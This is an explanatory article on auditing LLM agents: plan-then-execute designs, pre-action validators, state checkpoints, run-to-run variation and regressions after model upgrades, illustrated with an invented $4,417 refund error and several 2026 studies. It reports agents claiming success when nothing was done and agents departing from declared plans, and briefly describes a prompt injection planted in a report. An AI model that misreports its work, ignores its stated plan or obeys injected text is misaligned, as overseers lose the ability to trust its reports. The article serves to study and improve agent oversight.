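# Planners, validators and state checkpoints in LLM agents: auditing decisions and detecting regressions after a model upgrade

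## How an agent is built, and why a new model can change what it does

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, but it cannot issue the refund. An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests and query databases, and every few months they have to decide whether to put a newer or cheaper model inside an agent that already works.

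Someone has to be able to inspect an agent's decisions after the fact, and to notice when a new model, tool or prompt has made its behaviour worse. One way to do both is to split the agent into parts that each leave a record: a written plan, a check on every action, and a saved copy of the agent's state. The idea is plausible, and researchers have tested pieces of it, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

### The loop and the harness

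OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's coding agent, and most other agents work in much the same way:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the run so far.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments.
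3. If the model returned a tool call, the software runs the function. The model never touches the file or the payment system itself.
4. The software appends the result to the history and calls the model again.
5. When the model returns a message without a tool call, the loop ends.

*How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) traces the same path through the Codex source code, function by function. The step where the software appends the result matters because the model retains nothing from one call to the next, so its only record of the run is the text the software sends with each call. A wrong number that enters the history early stays there for every later call.

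Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and settings. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. This division helps auditors because they can read the harness line by line as ordinary code, which they can't do with a model's weights. It also explains why a model upgrade (replacing the model while the agent stays in service) can look trivial. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness does not depend on any one model, so an engineer can swap the model without changing the rest of the code.

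One run of the loop produces a trajectory, the ordered sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation.

### One run, recorded two ways

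Take an invented example. An online shop runs a refund agent, and a customer asks for money back on order 4417, a desk lamp that cost $38.00. The agent's plan is "look up order, check policy, issue refund, notify customer". The harness saves everything as one stream of text:

> The customer wants a refund on order 4417. I will look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund and notify the customer. Calling lookup_order for order 4417. Result: desk lamp, total $38.00, delivered 6 days ago, not yet refunded. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, so this order qualifies. Calling issue_refund with order 4417 and amount 4417.00. Result: success. Calling send_message. Result: sent. The customer has received a refund of $38.00.

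The model put the order number in the amount field, so the shop paid out $4,417.00. A careful reader can find the error in the middle of the paragraph, but a reviewer who skims to the last sentence will see a correct refund. A shop that handles a thousand refunds a day won't have someone to read each one carefully.

Now suppose that the same run, with the same mistake, had gone through an agent with separate parts.

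| Record | When the harness writes it | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Before the first tool call | 1. look up order; 2. check policy; 3. issue refund; 4. notify customer |
| State | After step 2 | order total 38.00; refunded 0.00; next: issue refund |
| Check | Before step 3 runs | proposed: issue_refund, order 4417, amount 4417.00; rule "delivered within 30 days": pass; rule "not already refunded": pass; verdict: allow |
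| State | After step 3 | order total 38.00; refunded 4417.00; next: notify customer |

The planner writes down the intended steps before the agent carries them out. A person or a program can later compare this plan with the actual tool calls. In this run the two match, because the agent carried out all four steps in the right order.

The validator is separate from the acting model and checks each proposed action before it runs. It allows the action, blocks it, or returns it to the model for correction, and it records the exact call, the rules it applied and the verdict. Here both rules passed, but neither checked the amount. A rule that compared the refund with the order total would have stopped the payment.

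A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state at one step, which a person can use to inspect the run or resume it. With checkpoints from before and after the payment, a two-line script can find the error by searching every run for refunds larger than the order.

Working systems already have parts like these, though they divide them differently. Codex stores each conversation as a "thread" in a small database, and *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* explains that a thread survives a restart and that users can resume it, fork it or roll it back. Rolling back does not undo a payment, however. If the shop in the refund example restores the checkpoint from before the payment, the agent's stored state returns to "refunded 0.00", but the $4,417.00 has still been paid out. For long coding jobs, Anthropic built a harness from three separate agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator),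 with structured files that pass context from one session to the next. An evaluator of that sort checks work after the generator has done it, which is fine for code that can be rewritten but too late to stop a wrong payment.

### What an auditor can ask

A person investigating the lamp refund may want to know what happened, which rule allowed it, or why the model chose that amount. People tend to use "explain" for all three, but the records are much more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

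The trajectory and the checkpoints are usually enough to establish what happened, provided that someone also checks the payment system's own ledger. The agent's state is the harness's record of the world and can be wrong, as Anthropic's flight example illustrates.

The validator's check record shows how the payment was allowed. Two rules passed, and no rule covered the amount. The free-text version contains only the model's statement that the policy allows refunds within 30 days, which is not evidence that any software applied the policy to this call.

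No record in the table contains the reason for the wrong number. Perhaps the tool's description called both arguments "number", or perhaps the model copied the figure that appeared most often in the prompt. The shop can ask the model, but the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its action. An engineer can learn more by renaming the field, running the case several hundred times with each name and counting the errors. If the errors disappear with the new name, the old name was part of the cause, although the experiment does not reveal the computation inside the model.

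### Why two runs of the same agent differ

The engineer needs several hundred runs because one rerun proves very little. The agent can act differently from one run to the next, so it might refund $38.00 when the shop reruns order 4417 even though nobody has fixed anything.

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model does not output a word directly. For every possible next token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) it computes a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

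p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities. Suppose that, when filling in the amount field, the model gives the correct figure a probability of 99.5% and the order number 0.5%, and that each is a single token. One refund in 200 will go wrong, and a test of twenty refunds has a 90% chance of missing the error. Halving the temperature squares the odds between the two tokens, from 199 to 1 to 39,601 to 1, which makes the error much rarer but also much harder to catch in testing.

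Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, but runs may still differ because inference (the computation that produces the scores) is often not bitwise reproducible. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for a given request. The scores then differ in their last digits. This usually has no effect, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the two runs then continue from different text.

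The data an agent reads also changes, so the agent will behave differently over time even if its model is deterministic. A month later, the same order lookup returns "delivered 36 days ago", and the right action is to refuse. Search results, prices and stock levels change by the hour.

Small differences add up over a long run because each step builds on the text of the steps before it. If an agent has a 98% chance of making the same choice as last time at each of 20 steps, it repeats the whole trajectory only about two-thirds of the time. So if an agent decides a refund differently the day after an upgrade, the upgrade may not be the cause. The term "regression" is best reserved for a change for the worse that exceeds the variation between runs of the unchanged system. Showing that one has occurred takes repeated runs and a statistical test.

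### Fixed versions, aliases and average scores

To compare an old model with a new one, people have to know which model was running. Providers commonly offer a model under two kinds of name. A fixed version name, such as "shopmodel-2026-03-01" (an invented example), refers to one set of weights. An alias, such as "shopmodel-latest", refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it, and the provider can switch versions without any change in the customer's code. A shop that uses the alias may go through a model upgrade without knowing. If its logs contain only the alias, an investigator cannot tell afterwards which model sent the $4,417.00.

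Pinning a fixed model version partly solves this. The model stays the same, but the harness, the tools and the provider's serving software can still change. Pinning also usually only postpones the upgrade, since providers retire old versions.

A new model usually has better benchmark scores, but these don't guarantee that a given application will improve. Suppose the old model solves 800 of 1,000 test tasks and the new model solves 850. The new model may have kept all 800 and added 50, or it may have gained 200 and lost 150. A task that the old model solved and the new one fails is a negative flip, and an application that consists mostly of such tasks gets worse even though the average improves. The refund agent does one narrow thing thousands of times, so the average over a thousand varied tasks has little bearing on its performance.

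A score can also rise for reasons other than better capability. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells a case from Buleandra, an engineer on Anthropic's Applied AI team. A newer model scored so much better on one evaluation that the result looked worth reporting to the research team as a real gain in capability. Buleandra first read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. In this evaluation, that habit happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize is a vendor, and this is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is believable. The same habit could also do harm in an application that has to add up every row of a ledger, where it could silently produce wrong totals.

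A model can also get the same score in two harnesses at very different costs. In a benchmark by Runta, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model solved 63.3% of the tasks in each of two harnesses. According to Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*, the median cost per solved task was $18.34 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and $3.28 in a DeepSeek harness. Playtech also cites an estimate by Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that smaller models' scores on coding-agent tests can move by 20 to 40 points depending on which harness their developers optimised them for. A score therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness, and it may not hold if either changes.

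Practitioners have come to a similar view. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, says that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Box now tests models and harnesses in combination. PayPal had a related problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a company's own examples. The work does not carry over to a new model, so the team has to repeat it each time.

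### What a model swap costs in practice

Some companies change models often. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that Vercel, which runs a gateway that routes requests to many models, estimates from its own traffic that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks. Vercel's gateway is designed to make switching easy, so the figure probably overstates how quickly companies that don't use it change models.

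For established applications there is a survey from October 2026 by VentureBeat, a technology trade publication, which Marshall reports. It asked people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had, in the past 12 months, replaced the model in a production system and kept the surrounding application in place. Of all respondents, 47% said yes. Among those whose companies had made a swap:

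- 70% said that it took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself;
- 36% said that it took more than a month;
- 13% said that it took almost no effort;
- 55% said that the new model performed as well as the old one or better.

The other 45% reported either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model.

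These numbers deserve some caution. They come from a monthly survey whose August wave, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), drew 221 responses, of which 169 qualified. The respondents chose to take part and came disproportionately from mid-sized companies outside the technology sector. Their mix shifts enough that the most popular agent platform changed between the June, July and August waves. If October's wave was about as large as August's, some 80 respondents had been through a swap, about ten of them found it easy, and the 70% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, before allowing for self-selection. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing a model is a matter of configuration. The survey did not cover which parts of the application the engineers reworked, so we cannot tell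 how many of those weeks went into repairing the agent and how many into finding out what the new model was doing differently.

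## Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

In the lamp refund, the plan and the tool calls matched, so an auditor could rule out a skipped step and look at the payment itself. That reasoning works only if agents usually follow their plans. If they often do something else, the plan in the log only records what the model wrote before it started, and an auditor who trusts it will misjudge what the agent did.

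Engineers call this design plan-then-execute. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe its parts in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. The planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a structured list, where each entry might contain a task description and the tool it needs. The executor then works through the list one entry at a time. It can be a plain loop in code, a small model that fills in the arguments, or a complete agent with its own loop. Some systems add a verifier, which checks the plan before anything runs, and a refiner, which fixes the problems the verifier finds.

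Del Rosario and colleagues recommend the design partly because an auditor can read the plan, and partly for security. The agent fixes its steps before it reads any web page or email, so an instruction hidden in one cannot add a step. The instruction can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. For example, an agent that plans to summarise a report and email the summary to the chief executive could send text that an attacker planted in the report.

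Both benefits depend on the executor following the plan. A loop in code can only run the listed steps, but an executor that is itself an agent receives each step as text in a prompt and may act differently.

### Three ways to run the same task

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how far agents depart from their own plans. The study came out of ADIA Lab in Abu Dhabi in September 2026, and it ran the same models on the same tasks under three conditions:

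- With no plan, the model works in a ReAct loop (short for "reason and act"), which is the agent loop described earlier with some reasoning before each action.
- With a plan and a generic executor, the model first picks a way of planning and writes a plan. The harness puts the plan into the prompt of the same ReAct loop, where nothing forces the model to follow it.
- With routing, the model declares one of four planning modes, and a fixed lookup table (the "router") sends the task to an executor written for that mode. The executor's code determines which step comes next.

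The four modes differ in when the plan can change and how many plans there are. In Predefined mode, the planner writes the whole plan at the start and never revises it. In Sequential mode, the agent carries out one step, reads the result and may then revise the rest. In Hierarchical mode, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals, splits those again where necessary, and assigns them to workers. In Search mode, the planner writes several competing plans, and the harness runs each one from a freshly reset environment. A model then uses a scoring rubric to pick the best run.

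The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, with tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from software projects. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None of these is a flagship model, so the numbers may not carry over to the strongest systems.

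To check whether an agent followed its plan in the second condition, the researchers wrote a rule-based verifier that runs after the agent has finished. It drops the parts of the plan that describe no action, then uses rules about action type and target to try to match each remaining step to an action in the trajectory. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the declared order. Extra actions in between are allowed. In one example from the paper, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The run passed even though the agent visited two countertops before it found the mug.

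### How often the plan survives

Most runs failed this test. The table gives the share of trajectories that kept the declared structure when a generic executor received the plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

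These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The main text gives a higher range for WebArena than the table does.

Agents preserved longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% of those with four or five, and 10% of those with eight to ten. Some of this decline is expected because every step must match for a plan to count as kept. A rate of 39% at four or five steps implies about an 81% chance of matching each step, which would preserve about 15% of nine-step plans, not far from the 10% observed. Gemma's results on ALFWorld are harder to explain this way. It kept 50% of four- and five-step plans, so compounding alone would leave about 36% at six or seven steps, but it kept only 5%. Most of its longer plans were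 hierarchical, and the generic executor preserved less than 1% of Gemma's hierarchical plans on ALFWorld, against 49% of its sequential ones, so a flat loop seems to have particular trouble with hierarchical plans.

The verifier's judgments are only approximate, however. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on only 71. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues reasonably conclude that the verifier is about as good as a person, but the low agreement also means that people can't reliably tell whether a given run followed its plan. The verifier may miss an equivalent action, such as taking the mug from a shelf when the plan mentions a countertop. It also fails a run that followed the plan for three steps and then got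 stuck, so the percentages mix departures from the plan with failures to finish.

Even so, we can be fairly confident that many departures were real. DeepSeek succeeded on 48% of ALFWorld tasks with the generic executor but kept its plan's structure on only 27%. Even if every run that kept the structure succeeded, roughly a fifth of all runs reached the goal by a route the verifier could not match to the plan. Someone who read only the plan and the outcome of those runs would have wrongly concluded that the plan had worked.

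An earlier study found the same looseness in coding agents. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, an open coding agent whose prompt tells the model to navigate to the bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. They scored each trajectory with a graded measure:

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur in the run. Order is the share of phases whose first occurrences come in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that appear in the plan, the run or both.

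The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it often omitted phases or did them in the wrong order. After an upgrade, the new model may therefore follow the same written plan less closely, or depart from it at a different step, even if the prompt is unchanged.

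A graded score suits research, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, pays the refund, checks the policy and then notifies the customer. All four phases occur and nothing else does, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Three of the four phases are in the right relative order, so order is 0.75. The overall compliance score is 0.91, even though the agent paid before checking whether the policy allowed it. For a few steps, a simple ordering rule, such as requiring the policy check before payment, is more useful than any average.

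### What an enforced plan guarantees

A logged plan is therefore evidence of what the agent did only if the executor's code forces the agent to follow the plan, or if a separate check compares the plan with the agent's actions.

Oota and colleagues did not run their verifier on the routed runs, because in those runs the executor dispatches the steps in the declared order and records that it has done so. They call such runs faithful by construction. But the prompts for the Predefined, Hierarchical and Search executors describe the worker's step as only a hint, which the worker should ignore if it does not match what the task needs. The record therefore proves, for example, that the harness sent step 3 to a worker after step 2, but not that the worker did step 3.

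Enforcing the order of a plan's steps does not ensure that the agent completes them. On SWE-bench Verified, in runs with a single random seed, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor declared an average of 13.7 units of work per task and completed 2.0. Hierarchical mode was still the most successful on that benchmark.

Restricting tool access enforces the plan more firmly. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that the harness give the executor only the tools that the current step requires. A refund agent on the step "check policy" would then have no refund tool, and an auditor could learn more from the record of dispatched steps about what the agent could have done. This restriction would not have stopped the $4,417.00 payment, which the agent made at the right step with the right tool, so catching it requires a check on the individual call.

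### Success rates and unequal budgets

The main results of the ADIA Lab study are task success rates. With DeepSeek, the rate rose from 0.48 with the generic executor to 0.92 with a matching one on ALFWorld, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is generous in two ways.

The higher figures come from applying the best single mode to every task, and the researchers could identify that mode only after running all four. Success was lower when the model chose its own mode. All conditions had the same limits on environment steps and tokens per turn, but Search had a larger budget overall because it made about 3.3 complete attempts per ALFWorld task and kept the best one. As a control, the researchers ran the plan-free agent three times per task and had the same kind of judge choose among the runs. DeepSeek's results were as follows.

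| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| No plan, three attempts and a judge | 0.526 | 0.410 |
| Plan handed to a generic executor | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Mode chosen by the model, matching executor | 0.721 | 0.415 |
| Best single mode for every task | 0.918 (Search) | 0.442 (Hierarchical) |

On ALFWorld, the extra attempts explain less than a fifth of the gap between no plan and Search. Even a perfect judge choosing among the three plan-free attempts would have scored only 0.600, so something about executing distinct plans did help.

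The coding result is much weaker. Three plan-free attempts reached 0.410, so the Hierarchical executor's advantage shrinks to about three points. This comparison is also inexact, because Hierarchical generally uses more tokens and model calls than a single plan-free run. DeepSeek did slightly worse with an unenforced plan in its prompt than with no plan.

Search also needs an environment that the harness can reset for each attempt, such as a household simulator or a copy of a code repository. It doesn't suit actions such as refunding a shop's customer, which an agent can't try several times to choose the best result.

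A plan that reads well is weak evidence that the run will succeed, which matters for anyone who intends to approve plans by reading them. In the study, a separate model scored each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the execution. Those scores barely correlated with task success, with coefficients between −0.18 and 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the generic executor averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its Search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

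### Checking the plan against rules

None of the checks so far tests whether a plan could work. An agent can faithfully follow an orderly plan that calls for refunding an order the shop has already refunded.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed using programs outside the language model to check its plans. The language model proposes a plan, and a set of these programs, called critics, tests it. Some critics check hard constraints against a formal model of the task. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds that feedback to the prompt and the language model tries again, so it has to produce a good plan eventually but not on the first attempt. Any plan the system outputs has passed every critic, so it is correct to the extent that the critics' rules are correct and complete.

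Their case rested partly on how badly models planned at the time. GPT-4 produced working plans for only about 12% of the problems in their tests. That figure is now out of date, but their argument against self-criticism has held up better. In a graph colouring experiment (assigning colours so that no two connected points share one), GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had already produced and replaced them.

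The approach suits model upgrades because the critics' guarantee does not depend on which model wrote the plan, so a team can replace the model and keep the rules. But somebody has to write those rules, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that language models can help draft them for experts to correct. Writing rules for refunds is a modest job, but it's hard to see what the formal model would contain for a task like "make this codebase easier to maintain".

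*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) examines how agents perform when such rules exist but nobody enforces them in advance. The test used 50 tasks written in plain English, ten of them impossible. Each task also had a model in PDDL, a formal language that lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. For example, a robot can pick up a ball only if it is in the same room as the ball and has a free gripper. The agents never saw the PDDL, but an established program called VAL used it to check every action.

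The researchers tested four models in two settings. In the offline setting, the model produced a complete plan, and VAL checked all of it. In the online setting, the agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time. Before each action, VAL re-checked all the previous actions together with the new one, and the episode ended if the new action's conditions did not hold.

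The best offline configuration solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, and the best online one solved 16. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because an online agent had enough budget to read the task description in four calls, write out a full plan and then execute it. Instead, the agents mostly acted straight away. Only 7% of their actions followed a fresh look at the state, and in 58% of the episodes where the agent acted, it never checked the state. About two-thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks ended because an action violated a precondition.

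The study also tested two popular remedies, a reflective memory and a critic, but neither beat the plain ReAct loop for any model. With reflective memory, the model writes itself a short lesson after a badly formed call. The critic is a second call to the same model that reviews each proposed action. With the critic, 66% of episodes ended in a violated precondition, against 67% without it, and the share that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic received the same history as the actor and could not inspect the state, so it had little chance of detecting what the actor had missed. On impossible tasks, the systems recognised the impossibility in only 8.9% of episodes across both settings.

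These results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both, which were all old by late 2026 and not trained for long reasoning. Each configuration ran once per task, and with 40 tasks an online difference had to be at least 22.5 points to be significant, so a modest benefit from the critic would have been missed. I would put more weight on the pattern of failure than on the percentages, because it suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should intercept impossible actions before they run. They leave open whether agents would recover after an action is blocked.

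### Surprises and stronger models

Many engineers doubt that explicit planners are worth keeping. One objection is that a fixed plan fails as soon as the environment differs from what the planner assumed. Another is that a strong model already has its own way of working, and an imposed plan may only interfere with it.

In ALFWorld, the agent starts without knowing where objects are, and DeepSeek did worst with the Predefined planner, which never revises its plan. Liu and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with a poor plan than with no plan. Adding sensible phases early in the plan, such as running the existing tests first, could also lower success when they clashed with the model's own strategy. Of the three models ADIA Lab tested on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek was the strongest without a plan, and the best planner improved its score by only 6 points, compared with 15 for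 Qwen and 16 for Gemma.

But the trend is not consistent. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek gained 48 points and Gemma 49. In the formal-semantics study, a prompt that made the model sketch subgoals before planning raised GPT-4o's offline success from 57.5% to 75%, while the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 25% to 22.5%. Neither change was significant after correction. Liu and colleagues found that the standard four-phase plan helped all four of their models, and repeating it every five steps helped further. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's slightly worse coding results with a plan in its prompt. The difference may be because ADIA Lab's harness blocked the agents from running tests, and two of the standard plan's four phases are testing.

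A reasonable way to handle surprises is to let the agent replan and to record each revision. Suppose the refund agent's lookup returns "already refunded". The harness saves a second version of the plan, "tell the customer when the refund was paid", with the lookup result that prompted it. An auditor can then compare each action with the version in force at the time, so a departure from the original plan is no longer suspicious in itself.

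An agent that rewrites its plan after every step will nearly always appear to follow it. In the ADIA Lab study, Sequential runs on ALFWorld completed 100% of their plan units, but DeepSeek solved only 63% of the tasks that way. Replanning also weakens the protection against instructions hidden in tool results, because the planner reads those results before it writes the next steps. The revisions therefore need checking too, and a plan that changes from "notify customer" to "issue second refund" should stop the run.

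For stronger models, the better question is which planner suits the model in use. ALFWorld success under each of the four modes was as follows.

| Mode | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predefined | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Sequential | 0.633 | 0.662 | 0.550 |
| Hierarchical | 0.840 | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| Search | 0.918 | 0.796 | 0.495 |

A team running DeepSeek would reasonably choose Search. If it then replaced DeepSeek with Gemma and kept the same planner, success would fall to 0.495, the lowest of Gemma's four results. Switching to Hierarchical would recover about ten points, though the exact gap is uncertain because Gemma's Search results varied widely between seeds. Mind2Web is a clearer case, since Gemma did best there with Predefined (0.147, against 0.086 with Search), while the other two models did best with Search. On SWE-bench Verified, all three did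 best with Hierarchical.

These models come from three different developers, and successive versions of one model may differ less. However, the choice can't safely be left to the new model. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declared modes among the tasks, success did not drop by more than chance would explain, so the models generally preferred certain modes rather than fitting the mode to the task. A team that upgrades its model should therefore rerun the comparison of planners on its own tasks, or it may blame the new model for a drop caused by the old planner.

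## Checking each action before it runs

To stop a mistake like the $4,417.00 refund, a validator has to compare the specific call with the shop's records before the payment runs. These validators are short programs, and several teams have measured how they affect an agent's work.

### Four rules for an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four small Python functions that run before an agent's tool calls. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy and changes a database through tools. The benchmark scores each run by the database's final state. The airline tools allow actions that the policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, whether or not the policy allows it.

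Reddy and colleagues call each function a gate. A gate is a fixed rule of the form

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The validator doesn't call a model or write anything. If it rejects a tool call, the tool never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection instead of a result.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same success rates, 30.8% without the gates and 43.1% with them.

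Blocking some of an agent's actions can make it succeed more often. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and falsely claims to have booked it this morning. The agent believes this and calls the tool, which cancels the reservation and reports success. Nothing in the transcript shows a mistake, so the agent has no reason to try to undo it, and the run will almost certainly end with the database in the wrong state. If a gate blocks the call, the reservation survives and the rejection gives the agent its first sign that something is wrong. On one benchmark task that tests this sort of deception, gated agents succeeded in 16 of 16 runs and ungated agents in at most 1 of 16.

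In 78% of the ungated agent's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. These silent failures made up about 137 of 250 runs, while the gates produced a net gain of only 31 runs. Most silent failures therefore either came from mistakes that the four rules did not cover or persisted because the agent did not recover after a block.

The gains came mainly on the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Rejections did not always help. On one task the agent kept being rejected by the same gate and failed all five runs.

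Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each blocked call should have been blocked, based on whether the benchmark's reference solution made the same call. They pooled several runs for this audit, which gave the following results for the four gates.

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown-segment rules exclude | 161 | 161 |
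| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | Baggage updates that misprice free bags or wrongly remove bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, but this wasn't apparent from the overall improvement. A validator can be as faulty as the agent it checks, so someone has to read a sample of its rejections.

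### Where the gain disappears

The experiment is limited because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but there were only five runs per task and the confidence interval for the gain nearly reached zero. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for that result in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They ran GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench's airline tasks with different rules and a different simulated customer, and success rose from 63.0% to 77.5%.

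The same approach did not improve the success rate in τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already block most forbidden calls. On eight tasks, the rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the noise. Reddy and colleagues traced most of the drop to a bug that made a gate reject corrected calls.

A larger study, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), found no gain in task success. It tested five Qwen models with 45 rules for the airline, retail and telecom domains, written in Lean, a programming language also used to prove properties of programs. The rules blocked every call they forbade, but task success was 72.7% without them and 70.9% with them, which is not a significant difference. When the model was told that its call had not run but not why, success fell significantly, to 68.9%.

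These findings are more consistent than they first appear. Sankar and colleagues found that forbidden calls had changed the database in at least 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, or about 2%, so the rules had little damage to prevent. In the airline experiment, by contrast, gates fired in a third of GPT-4o mini's runs. A validator raises success when the agent often attempts forbidden changes and the tools would let them through. In other cases, it may still be useful as a safeguard but probably won't improve scores.

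### One refund, step by step

The shop in the refund example could add a rule like this:

```python
def amount_within_balance(call, db):
    order = db.get_order(call.order_id)
    balance = order.total - order.refunded
    if 0 < call.amount <= balance:
        return "allow", None
    return "reject", f"Amount must be above 0 and at most {balance}."
```

The lamp refund would then go as follows:

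1. The model proposes a refund of 4417.00 on order 4417, and the harness holds the call.
2. The validator reads the order from the shop's database. The total is 38.00, the shop has refunded nothing so far, and the courier delivered the lamp six days ago. The validator ignores what the conversation says about any of this.
3. It applies the rules. The delivery date passes, and so does the check for an earlier refund. The amount fails, because 4417.00 is more than 38.00.
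4. The verdict is "reject", so the payment function never runs.
5. The model receives the reason: "Amount must be above 0 and at most 38.00."
6. The model proposes a refund of 38.00. The validator reads the order again, applies every rule again and allows the call.

An auditor would read a decision record for each proposal.

| Field | First proposal | Revised proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's model | shopmodel-2026-03-01 | shopmodel-2026-03-01 |
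| Proposed call | issue_refund, order 4417, amount 4417.00 | issue_refund, order 4417, amount 38.00 |
| Facts read | total 38.00; refunded 0.00; delivered 6 days ago | total 38.00; refunded 0.00; delivered 6 days ago |
| Database revision | 88210 | 88210 |
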